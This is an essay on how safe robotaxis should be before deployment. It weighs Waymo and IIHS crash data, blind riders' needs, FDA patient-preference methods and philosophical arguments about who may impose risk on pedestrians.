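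In one example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios modelled, and in the short run in most of them.

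Very little of this gain comes from the initial 10% improvement in safety. If 40,000 people die on the roads each year and cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving, those cars save about 400 lives a year. They save far more lives later, when they are much safer and many people already use them. If companies could improve their cars just as quickly with simulation and small supervised fleets, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

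The public might also refuse to put up with the crashes along the way. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt, and she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND says that he had no influence on the report.)

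Nine years later, Waymo's cars are far more than 10% safer. The company reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Per mile, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. These figures include people hurt outside the car and crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

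An independent analysis gives similar results for injuries. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes between 2021 and 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period and had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that people would normally report to the police.

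We can compare this record with what the public asked for. If a car has 81% fewer crashes, it has 19% as many, so it is about 5.3 times as safe (1 ÷ 0.19).

| | Harm | Times as safe as human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demanded in China | Injury | 2.4 |
| Demanded in South Korea | Injury | 4.0 |
| Demanded in China | Death | 4.7 |
| Demanded in South Korea | Death | 5.5 |
| IIHS study of Waymo, 2021–2024 | Injury | 5.3 |
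| Waymo's own figures, to June 2026 | Injury | 5.6 |
| Waymo's own figures, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | About 19 |

Waymo seems to have passed both the public's threshold and the human-driver benchmark for injuries. It has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The comparison with the public's threshold is also rough, because the respondents in Asia judged deaths and injuries per head of population, while the American figures are crashes per mile, and Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in cities with little snow.

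For Waymo, then, the choice between a lenient and a strict threshold matters much less than it did in 2017. It still matters for companies with less proven cars, but the argument that delay leads to more deaths is weaker for them than it was, because a newcomer's car that is 10% safer than a human driver might take some of its passengers from Waymo, whose cars are safer still. IIHS could not work out crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver. Regulators would need that mileage to hold a company to a crash-rate benchmark.

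### Which human driver?

Somebody has to decide which driver "safer than a human driver" refers to. The average crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister must draw up safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that these principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would have been without those vehicles.

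The first aim would probably rule out the car that Kalra and Groves wanted to allow. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles on average, and careful, competent ones have 3. A car 10% safer than average has 3.6. It would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would not meet the British standard. A car that meets the first aim could still fail the second, because a car with half the crash rate that drives three times as far will cause more crashes in total.

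The British standard is also hard to check against crash records. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. A regulator can estimate how such a driver would have handled particular situations, though this takes more judgement than counting crashes.

The UK government invited any member of the public to respond to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles published in June, so ministers have not left these choices entirely to experts. PACTS (2024), a British road safety council, noted in a briefing that the government also planned a principle of equality and fairness, so that self-driving vehicles would not adversely affect vulnerable road users. That principle would protect people from harm, but as described it would not let a large benefit to disabled passengers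 justify a less strict threshold.

One benchmark for everyone can also allow very different amounts of danger in different cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars operate, and 1.95 in the equivalent parts of Phoenix. A robotaxi with a rate of 1.95 would have 71% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but the same rate as those in Phoenix.

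People who accept the crash figures still disagree about the benchmark. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues instead that human drivers are so dangerous that being safer than they are proves little. It points out that public transport is much safer than any car, and that crash counts leave out robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or park in bike lanes. More crash data would not settle what a city should compare robotaxis with or which harms it should count.

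### Who disappears in the average

The main objection to both kinds of single threshold is that they give almost no weight to the people with the most to gain. Most adults can already drive, so the typical respondent in a national survey compares a robotaxi with her own car. Suppose a regulator asks 100 people for the highest risk of death they would accept per ride. Ninety-eight answer 2 in a million, like the sighted rider in the worked example, and two answer 10 in a million, like the blind rider. The median is 2 in a million and the mean is 2.16 in a million. The two blind people barely affect the result, even though the regulator counted everyone equally.

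The number of people with a good alternative to a self-driving car matters more here than the number with a driving licence. Of the 292 Chinese students who imagined a taxi ride, 207 had no driving experience, and as a group the students still accepted less risk from the self-driving car than from the human driver. But the taxi driver in their question was sure to take them. A blind woman with a guide dog can't count on that, because drivers often refuse to take her.

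A benchmark based on human crash rates has the same gap, but for a different reason. It leaves out the benefit of a trip (B in the simple rule), so it sets the same limit for a ride that gets a blind person to work and one that saves a sighted person the trouble of parking.

Someone who wants the public to decide can reply that "everyone counts equally" can mean that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it, rather than that everyone answers only for herself. In the worked example, the blind rider gains from a service that the sighted rider would refuse, and the sighted rider loses nothing as a passenger if it runs. A fair-minded sighted person who knew this could support the service without wanting to use it, much as people without children vote for school budgets. She may still object to the danger to pedestrians.

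An American survey gives this reply some support. In *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, Ehsani, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,265 adults whether they would support self-driving cars on the streets of their own community. At first, 26.4% said they would. Respondents then read that such cars could make trips very cheap and provide free or low-cost rides for older people who can't drive, people on low incomes and people with impaired vision. Support then rose to 49.7% if the cars were widely used to transport older people, 50.5% if they served people on low incomes, and 54.3% if they served people with impaired vision.

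The rise of 28 percentage points is large, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from concern for blind people. The researchers asked the same people before and after they read the statement, with no comparison group that answered twice without reading it. Some respondents may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The promise of free or cheap rides could have won support by itself, and since the three groups of beneficiaries produced similar results, impaired vision may have added little. The researchers also excluded 211 people who had strongly supported the cars from the start when they analysed the change, which makes the before and after figures harder to compare.

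A supporter of fixed benchmarks could argue from the same result that opinion is too unstable to set a threshold, since one short paragraph roughly doubled support. I think this reading is less convincing, because the paragraph added relevant information missing from the first question.

 A frightening news story can move people just as far without telling them much about the risk.

Like the surveys of blind and sighted people, however, this one measured support, not how much risk people would accept. Researchers could repeat the Chinese survey and tell a random half of the respondents who would gain from the cars, to test whether knowing about other people's benefits makes the public willing to accept more risk.

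Even an informed public has to guess how much a ride is worth to someone else. If sighted people estimate a blind rider's benefit at 4 when it is really 10, they will set the risk limit too low for her, even if they mean to be generous. They could also guess too high, since about half of the blind and low-vision Americans who had ridden in a self-driving car did not find it fully accessible.

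## The case for giving more weight to those who gain most

Sighted people have to guess what a robotaxi ride is worth to a blind person, but a regulator could ask blind people directly and let their answers count for more. Supporters of this view say that every safety threshold trades a benefit against a danger, and that the people who would get most of the benefit should have the largest say in setting it. They needn't claim that blind people are braver than others or that their lives matter more. Part of the argument is much older than self-driving cars and comes from the care of people with intellectual disabilities.

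### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* after a study tour of Denmark and Sweden. (The term in the title was standard then and is offensive now.) Perske (1972) argued that carers harm disabled people when they shield them from every danger, because people grow up partly by taking ordinary risks, and someone who never takes any loses standing in the eyes of others. He wanted disabled people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk.

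Several of Perske's examples concern travel. In Stockholm, young people with intellectual disabilities had to learn to find their own way to a youth club's rooms in the city centre before they could become full members. The club sometimes took members to a part of the city they had never visited and left them to get home alone, which meant asking strangers for directions and working out which bus to take. Perske also saw people with intellectual disabilities operating heavy punch presses in factories. One foreman taught deaf workers to watch their lathe closely because they could not hear when it was about to break.

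Housing rules provide the best example of a double standard. When a small group of people with intellectual disabilities wanted to live in a two-storey house, some local governments demanded an outside fire escape, special exits and an expensive fire detection system. A professional who moved his family of the same size into the same house did not have to install any of these. Each precaution probably made the house a little safer, but together they made an ordinary home harder to provide. Perske concluded that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

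Perske's evidence is what he saw on the tour. He gives no injury figures, and he only conjectures that the factory workers stayed safe because their foremen expected them to. His case therefore depends on the principle that disabled people are entitled to the risks other people run. He asks for normal risks, matched to what each person can do. That would rule out a stricter threshold for blind passengers than for sighted ones, but it doesn't obviously justify letting a blind passenger face a risk of 10 in a million when the limit for everyone else is 2 in a million.

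Supporters have a stronger argument if they start from the risks people take in ordinary life. A sighted person takes a risk whenever she drives to work, and nobody asks her to justify it. A blind person can make the same journey by car only if someone or something else drives. If she is entitled to the same ordinary life, she should be allowed to take at least as much risk as drivers take on the same trip. On this view, a robotaxi as safe as a human driver would be safe enough for her, and requiring it to be four or five times as safe, as people in China and South Korea wanted, would be overprotective.

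### Who knows what dependence costs

Disability activists use the slogan "Nothing about us without us" to claim a say in decisions about their own lives. A regulator who keeps robotaxis off the road makes such a decision for blind people, since it determines whether they can travel alone. Blind people are a small minority, so an equal vote gives them almost no control over a rule that affects them far more than others. This weakens a possible reply from supporters of a single public threshold, that blind people had the same vote as everyone else.

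Supporters also claim that disabled people know best what it is like to depend on others. An official can count the minutes a blind woman spends waiting for a lift, but she knows how it feels to ask her brother for one again, or to turn down an evening out because she isn't sure of getting home. In the simple rule, this makes her the best judge of B, the benefit of the ride over her next-best option, and probably of H, how bad the harm would be for her. But she needs the same data as anyone else to estimate p, the probability of a crash. Even her estimate of B may be wrong if she has never taken a robotaxi and doesn't know how hard it can be to find one at the kerb.

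It is less clear how much extra weight her answer should get. In the earlier example, 98 sighted people would accept a risk of 2 in a million and two blind people would accept 10 in a million, so the ordinary average is 2.16. If the regulator weights answers by benefit and counts a blind person's answer five times as much as a sighted person's, the average rises only to about 2.7. Raising it to 5 in a million would require counting each blind person's answer about 29 times as much, and that number would be hard to defend over any other.

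A regulator could instead stop averaging and ask whether the people who would use a product could reasonably accept its risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices can be sold, already does something close to this.

### How to measure a maximum acceptable risk

American law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable health benefit against its probable risk of injury or illness. FDA economist Gebben's talk *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* traces the agency's interest in patients' views of that balance to guidance from 2012, which recognised that patients differ in risk tolerance. The FDA now invites companies to submit patient preference information, meaning evidence of how desirable or acceptable patients find their options.

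Some of this evidence takes the form of a maximum acceptable risk. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium's *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Framework Report* (2015) pairs that term with "minimum acceptable benefit", the smallest benefit for which a patient would accept a given risk. Researchers can estimate both with a choice experiment.

They begin by finding out which outcomes matter to patients. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, a study of epilepsy drugs, researchers interviewed patients, had them rank outcomes and consulted a group of physicians. In a study of weight-loss devices, which the FDA sponsored and published in 2015, the outcomes included how much weight a person would lose and for how long, the risk of death, side effects, the type of operation and restrictions on diet.

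Respondents then see pairs of imaginary devices. One might bring a large weight loss with a small risk of death, and the other a smaller loss with no such risk. Useful pairs make the respondent give something up, because if one device were better in every way, the choice would not show how people weigh one feature against another.

To turn these choices into a weight for each feature, researchers need a model of how appeal affects choice. A common one is:

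share choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(appeal of A − appeal of B)).

If A and B are equally appealing, half of the respondents choose each. If about 73% choose A, its appeal is 1 unit higher. A computer finds the weights that best fit all the choices together. The maximum acceptable risk is then the risk that uses up all the appeal of the benefit:

maximum acceptable risk = (appeal of the benefit − appeal lost to other drawbacks) ÷ appeal lost per unit of risk.

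The FDA's study used an online panel of 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30. It found that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% (1 in 10,000) risk of death if they lost about 10% of their body weight for five years. The weights in the table are invented, but the first column reproduces that result. The second column shows a patient who minds the risk of death twice as much.

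| | Risk-tolerant patient | More cautious patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal of losing 10% of body weight for five years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Appeal lost to the operation, diet and side effects | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Appeal lost for each 1 in 10,000 risk of death | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Maximum acceptable risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Weight loss needed to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 14% |

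In the last row, appeal is assumed to rise in proportion to weight loss. Both patients get the same benefit, so the difference between them is their risk tolerance.

Such a number is less reliable when respondents misunderstand the risks. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016), guidance for companies and the agency's own staff, recommends showing pictures alongside figures, such as a grid of 100 people with two in black for a 2% risk. It also recommends stating both the chance of harm and the chance of avoiding it, because in one experiment more people chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. For people who answer without an interviewer, it recommends a tutorial and a quiz first.

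Researchers can also check whether answers change with the size of the risk. Someone who treats risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 alike hasn't shown how much risk she would accept. *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (2013), a conference abstract on weight-loss devices, reports a test of this kind. It also describes a spreadsheet the researchers then built to calculate how much benefit would offset a given device's risks.

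For robotaxis, researchers would also have to decide what period to ask about. A patient has the operation once, but a passenger who accepts a risk of 10 in a million on each ride reaches a total risk of 1 in 10,000 after ten rides. It would make more sense to ask her about a year of travel than about a single trip.

### What the FDA did with the answers

In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro, an implant that reduces appetite by blocking signals in the vagus nerve with electrical pulses. RTI International, whose health research unit ran the preference study with the FDA, says this was the first time such a study had affected a new device's approval.

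The Maestro needed the help because it had missed its targets. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary of the trial, which assigned 162 people to a working device and 77 to a sham, and gave everyone advice on diet and exercise. After a year, people assigned to the working device had lost an average of 24.4% of their excess weight, compared with 15.9% in the sham group. The difference was 8.5 percentage points, and the company had aimed for at least 10. About 4% of the people assigned to the working device had a serious complication from the device or its implantation. The figure was about 9% when problems from general surgery were included, and nobody died.

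Participants had an average BMI of 40.9, and the trial counted everything above a BMI of 25 as excess, or about 39% of a typical participant's weight. By a rough calculation, people with the working device therefore lost about 9.5% of their total body weight, close to the 10% that a risk-tolerant patient in the preference study would require to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device accounted for only about 3 percentage points. The summary covers 18 months of results, while the patient in the preference study wanted the weight loss to last five years. A trial with no deaths among some 160 people can also only rule out a death rate above roughly 2%, which is 200 times the 1 in 10,000 risk.

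So the FDA had an estimate of what patients would accept, but the trial could not show that the Maestro met it, which left much to the agency's judgement. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the FDA said it had relied on the trial, an expert panel's advice and its survey, which had found that "a group of patients would accept risks" of this kind for the expected weight loss. Most of the panel had already supported approval in June 2014, so the FDA might well have approved the device without the survey.

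JD Supra's *Power to the Patients* quotes an FDA blog post that states the policy more generally. If a subset of well-informed patients would value a product's benefits more than its risks, the agency may approve it for that group, with a label that says who they are. For the Maestro, the label set limits by weight and medical history. It covered adults with a BMI of 40 to 45, or of 35 to just under 40 with a related illness, who had failed at least one supervised weight-loss programme in the previous five years. The FDA did not require proof that a patient was risk-tolerant. Cautious patients could simply decline the operation. (The device has since gone off sale, as the FDA notes in *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices*.)

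The 2016 guidance supports the same approach with hypothetical cases. In one, an implant for advanced hearing loss works no better than an ordinary hearing aid and carries a small risk of damaging the facial nerve. A sizeable group of patients dislike hearing aids enough to accept that risk, and the FDA may approve the implant for them. Approval doesn't require evidence that most people with hearing loss agree. The criterion is a "significant number of reasonable and well-informed patients", though the guidance doesn't specify how many that is.

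In another hypothetical case, the FDA refuses to approve a cosmetic implant that often needs a second operation, even though some patients would accept it. The manufacturer could make the implant more durable, so the agency may tell the company to do that first. The patients' willingness counts as evidence, but it doesn't make an avoidable risk acceptable.

The FDA replaced this guidance in March 2026. The FDA's official notice, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), extends the use of patient preferences from approval decisions to the whole life of a device, including early trials and enforcement. The new guidance does not bind the agency or companies, and Gebben says that the definition of patient preference information is unchanged. The FDA Group's *FDA Finalizes Updated Guidance on Patient Preference Information* (2026), a consultancy's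 summary, confirms that the FDA may still approve a device for a subset of patients, and may still refuse a device that some patients want if it finds the risk unreasonable.

The precedent is real, but regulators have made little use of it. Some time after the 2016 guidance, *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* found that the FDA had used patient preference information in only five completed marketing decisions. European regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* said they rarely receive such studies and don't consider them systematically. Research with disabled people continues. For example, *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a choice experiment on ways of attaching an artificial leg, intended to inform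 regulators.

### Have blind people settled for too much risk?

A critic can accept the method and still distrust the answers, because people with few options often come to want less. Philosophers call these reduced wants adaptive preferences, and Jon Elster and Martha Nussbaum have both warned against taking them at face value. A blind woman who has spent years being left on kerbs and crossing dangerous roads may accept a dangerous car because she no longer expects anything better. If so, a threshold based on her judgement would build her low expectations into the rules.

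Adaptation could also make her too cautious. The fox stops wanting what he can't have, and a blind person might stop caring much about going out. In the worked example, she values the robotaxi trip at 12 and her next-best option at 2, so B is 10. If years at home have led her to value the trip at only 7, B falls to 5 and her ceiling falls from 10 in a million to 5 in a million. Her ceiling would be too high only if she had adapted to danger. If she had come to see a fatal crash as half as bad as she otherwise would, her ceiling would double from 10 in a million to 20 in a million.

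The surveys offer little evidence that blind people have stopped wanting to go out. When Bennett and colleagues asked blind people about driverless vehicles, the largest theme was hope for freedom and independence. It is unclear whether some blind people have become too used to danger.

Elizabeth Barnes and other philosophers reply that the charge of adaptive preference unfairly discounts disabled people's testimony. If a critic believes a blind woman when she refuses the robotaxi but attributes her acceptance to her poor options, nothing she says can count in favour of the ride.

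The critic also seems to apply the charge selectively. The Chinese survey showed that sighted people live with road deaths far above the level they call acceptable. Drivers have got used to this danger, many of them in places with no good alternative to a car, yet hardly anyone suggests that regulators should ignore their views for that reason.

This reply doesn't show that every preference deserves the same trust. A person may have adapted, and it would also be patronising to assume that disabled people never do. But the critic needs evidence besides the preference itself, and should ask for the same evidence about everyone. The FDA's quizzes and consistency checks can help show whether people understand what they are accepting, but not whether they would choose differently after living with better options.

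Researchers could test that by offering the same benefit for the same risk to blind people in cities with good transport and in cities with bad transport. People with bad transport would probably be keener on an actual robotaxi, since they gain more from it. But if they also accepted more risk when the benefit was equal, that would be some evidence that they had grown used to danger. None of the surveys of blind people described earlier made this comparison.

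### A reasonable choice among bad options

Suppose the blind rider is well informed and her preferences have not adapted to her circumstances. She accepts a risk of 10 in a million because her other options are poor, and she is right to. One can still object that the remedy for poor options is to improve them.

A threshold based on her judgement would become less strict the worse her city treated her. If the city cut its last services for disabled people and her next-best option became worthless, her B would rise from 10 to 12, the full value of the trip, and her ceiling would rise to 12 in a million. A company could then sell a more dangerous service in cities that neglect blind people, and those cities could use the robotaxis to justify continuing to neglect them.

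Supporters can accept all of this and still let her ride. Taking the robotaxi can be rational for her, given the options she has today, even if society owes her better ones. That obligation is a reason for the city to run better services and enforce the law on guide dogs. It isn't much of a reason for a regulator to refuse the robotaxi, because a refusal would take away her best option without improving the others.

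Medical regulators reason in a similar way. When the FDA reviews a device for a rare condition, the law requires it to consider what other treatments are available. The 2016 guidance gives the hypothetical example of a replacement heart valve for children who would otherwise have to wait until they are big enough for an existing one. The operation is riskier at first, but most parents in a survey still prefer it, and the FDA may approve it. The lack of alternatives counts in favour of approval. The comparison isn't exact, because taxi drivers and city councils are responsible for many of a blind person's bad options, whereas nobody is to blame for the size of a child's heart. Permitting a riskier technology for blind people can therefore weaken the pressure on those drivers and councils to improve, as they should.

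Refusal makes more sense where it would improve the product, as in the FDA's example of the cosmetic implant. Suppose the robotaxi has a fatal crash risk of 5 in a million, and a ban would force the company to bring it down to 2 in a million within a year. Each ride leaves the blind rider 5 units better off at the current risk (10 minus an expected harm of 5) and 8 units better off at the lower risk. Under a year's ban, she loses 5 units for every ride she would have taken, then gains 3 for each later ride until the safer car would have arrived anyway. If she rides equally often throughout, she comes out ahead only if the company would otherwise have taken more than two years and eight months to make the improvement. So even a regulator who cares only about blind passengers might sometimes refuse a service that those passengers would accept, but the regulator would need good reason to think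 that refusal will speed up the improvement.

These arguments work best where the person who accepts the risk also bears it. An adult who chooses an implant bears most of its risk herself, so if a risk-tolerant minority of patients judge badly, the harm falls mostly on them. A robotaxi puts pedestrians who never agreed to the ride at risk as well as its passenger, and her need for the trip gives her no authority to accept that risk for them.

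## The case for asking those who bear the risk

Some philosophers hold that a passenger's gain, however large, doesn't by itself entitle anyone to expose a pedestrian to risk. On this view, a safety threshold would have to be one the pedestrian could accept too.

### Benefits that go to someone else

Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, a technology is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total expected harms. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2000) objects that this ignores who gets the benefits and who gets the harms. He gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic value to Sweden as a whole outweighs the total risk to health. The people next door bear all of that risk and receive a small share of the money.

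He also notices that economists are much stricter about money than risk analysts are about danger. By the usual standard in economics, a gain to one person can't make up for a loss to another, so an official may not take a rich man's money just because a poor woman would gain more from it. Yet risk analysts would let the rich man expose the poor woman to danger against her will if he gained enough.

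Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for sending the repairman and 10 for releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. Many people will disagree, since about ten neighbours would probably die instead. But even people who disagree would probably feel that they owed the repairman an explanation, and that the number of deaths isn't the only thing that matters.

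Hansson's alternative starts from each person's moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, which good enough reasons can override. Anyone who wants to put a pedestrian in danger then has to justify exposing her in particular. It isn't enough to show that the risk is small compared with what other people gain.

### A limit of zero

Under the simple rule, a person's ceiling is B ÷ H. A bystander who never rides in a robotaxi gets no benefit from a stranger's trip. Her B is 0, and with H at 1,000,000 her ceiling is

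0 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.

She should therefore refuse a risk of 5 in a million, or even 5 in a billion. By the same reasoning, she should refuse all human-driven cars, because a stranger's drive to work doesn't benefit her either. Hansson rejects a rule that would allow a risk only if the exposed person gains more than she risks, because it could stop all traffic and almost all technology. Requiring everyone's actual consent fails in the same way, because she and her neighbours could veto each other's driving.

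Hansson's solution is reciprocity. We can both be better off if each of us may drive past the other. People can also exchange different risks, as when you live near a factory whose products I use and I live near one whose products you use. Hansson concludes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He requires the system to be equitable because a society could give all the dangerous jobs to one class and still leave that class slightly better off than it would be with no society.

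In the simple rule, B is then the bystander's yearly gain from the whole traffic system, and p is her yearly chance of being killed by other people's traffic. If driving, deliveries and ambulances are together worth 100 units a year to her, she can accept a risk of up to 100 in a million a year.

Blind people have had a poor deal from this exchange. For more than a century, they have borne the risk of other people's driving without being able to drive themselves. They gain from deliveries and lifts, but probably less than drivers do. If the system is worth only 30 units a year to a blind woman, her ceiling is 30 in a million, although she crosses the same roads as everyone else. Reciprocity therefore gives her an argument for robotaxis in addition to need. She has long put up with the danger from other people's trips, so it seems fair for them to put up with some danger from hers.

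Wheelchair users can't yet make that argument for themselves, because they can't board robotaxis, even though the cars expose them to risk. A power wheelchair user who had tried a demonstration vehicle told Heydarian and colleagues that its ramp would need to come down on the kerb, because at street level it would be too steep to be safe.

Compensation can also raise a bystander's ceiling. If a robotaxi company pays her 5 units a year, her B is 5 and she can accept a risk of 5 in a million. But the timing of the payment matters. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Each person under the flight path had a one in a million chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay each victim $500,000 or pay everyone under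 the flight path 50 cents in advance. The two offers have the same expected value, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to remind Jeb of his 50 cents after the accident. The money should go to the people who get hurt. That can work for a broken leg, but no payment can compensate a pedestrian who dies.

A lower crash rate needs no payment at all. Robotaxis may replace some of the human drivers who already endanger the bystander, so she should look at the change in her risk. She has reason to accept the robotaxis if

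B + (old risk − new risk) × H > 0.

If they reduce her yearly risk from 20 to 15 in a million, she gains 5 units, even though her B is still 0.

This is a strong answer for Waymo, whose cars, by its own figures, have 93% fewer pedestrian-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. At 7% of the human rate, robotaxis could drive about 14 miles for every human-driven mile they replace (1 ÷ 0.07) before pedestrians as a group were worse off. Robotaxis need some of that margin because they also drive without passengers, and a blind person's new trips may not replace anybody's driving. But this is an average across all pedestrians, and the fleet could still be more dangerous for some of them.

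### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, uses a three-party model that sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it, or decide about it. One person can have several of these roles, and Hansson looks for ethically suspect combinations. This section applies the model to robotaxis.

| | Exposed to crashes | Benefits | Decides |
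| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind passenger | Yes | Gains independence | Whether to ride |
| Pedestrian who never rides | Yes | Only if roads become safer | Nothing |
| Wheelchair user who can't board | Yes | Only if roads become safer | Nothing |
| Robotaxi company | No | Earns fares | How cautiously the cars drive |
| Regulator | No more than anyone else | None directly | Whether the cars may operate |

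The company has the most worrying combination, because it profits from a risk that it controls and other people bear. That is a reason for outside supervision even if its managers are honest. A blind woman can appear in two rows on the same day if she walks past robotaxis on her way to work and takes one home.

Her two roles also complicate the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. Reanalysis did not support Chauncey Starr's ratio of 1,000 between the two. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of a 1980 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes the belief that involuntary risks need stricter standards as a common view that might need revision.

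Involuntary risks tend to differ from voluntary ones in other ways too. A power station might kill many people at once, and its neighbours have no control over it and may gain little from it, while a skier mostly endangers herself for her own pleasure. People who seem to dislike involuntary risk may instead dislike catastrophes or unfairness. A robotaxi crash at a crossing would probably kill one or two people at most, so fear of catastrophe would be a weak reason for a strict threshold, but unfairness could be a good one.

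Whether a risk is voluntary also depends on the person's alternatives. A blind passenger chooses the robotaxi, but her alternatives are poor. She has even less choice about being a pedestrian, because she can't drive. A strict standard for involuntary risk would therefore protect her more than it protects someone who goes everywhere by car.

Bystanders would not necessarily demand a ban if asked. In *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023) analysed 726 responses to a 2019 survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing self-driving cars. An Uber test car had hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona the year before. The death did not change how 442 respondents felt about sharing the road with such cars, while it made 263 more negative and 21 more positive.

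Even so, about 71% of respondents fully or somewhat approved of companies testing self-driving cars on the city's streets, and 18% disapproved. On a five-point scale of how safe they felt, 62% gave self-driving cars one of the top two ratings, compared with 17% for human-driven cars. But about 85% thought companies should have to report all safety-related incidents, and about half wanted a human to take over the driving in active school zones.

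Half of the respondents were members of BikePGH, the local cycling organisation that ran the survey, so the sample was not typical of pedestrians. Because the survey did not ask about disability, its results can't show whether disabled pedestrians felt equally safe.

### A rule that each person could accept

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, explains why a pedestrian's objection might prevail over a large total benefit. Under this theory, an action is wrong if every set of rules that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on her own behalf, and small objections do not add up to a big one. In an example from Endörfer, it would be wrong to kill a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

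Contractualism also helps blind passengers, because it compares people one at a time. An average of public opinion gives very little weight to a few people with a great deal to gain. Under contractualism, a blind woman's loss of independence counts for more than the minor inconvenience of any number of sighted passengers. Contractualists still have to weigh her claim against the pedestrian's, and the result depends on how they account for probabilities.

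Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that we should judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
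| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whose genes make the vaccine useless die. Doctors know who they are |

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives each child a life worth 8, while vaccine 2 gives each child an expected value of 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Frick chooses vaccine 2 because beforehand it offers every child the best prospects, even though about 1,000 children will die. He rejects vaccine 3, which kills the same number, because it never offered those 1,000 children good prospects.

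Scanlon originally judged by the harm people would end up suffering, which is the ex post view. With vaccine 2, some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than anybody's complaint about a paralysed leg, so this view favours vaccine 1. Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick.

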